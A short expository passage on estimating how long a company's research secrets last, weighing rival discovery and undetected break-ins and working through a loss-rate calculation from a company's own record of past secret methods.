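The rate of independent discovery depends on how many rivals are working on the same problem and how close they are to solving it, and companies try to hide both from one another. The rate is probably rising as AI models do more of the research, so even a good estimate from two years ago could be too low. The rate of successful break-ins is unknown too, because companies can count only those they detect.

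A company could still use its own history to estimate how long its secrets last, without separating these causes. It could list its past secret methods, with the date it developed each one and the date the method first appeared in a rival's work. Suppose it had twenty such methods, whose times as secrets added up to 30 years, and fifteen had since appeared elsewhere. The combined rate of loss would be 15 divided by 30, or 0.5 a year, which gives an average life of two years. The 30 years include the time the other five have stayed secret, so this avoids the historian's mistake of counting only secrets that came out. The estimate would still be too high if a rival was secretly using one of those five.
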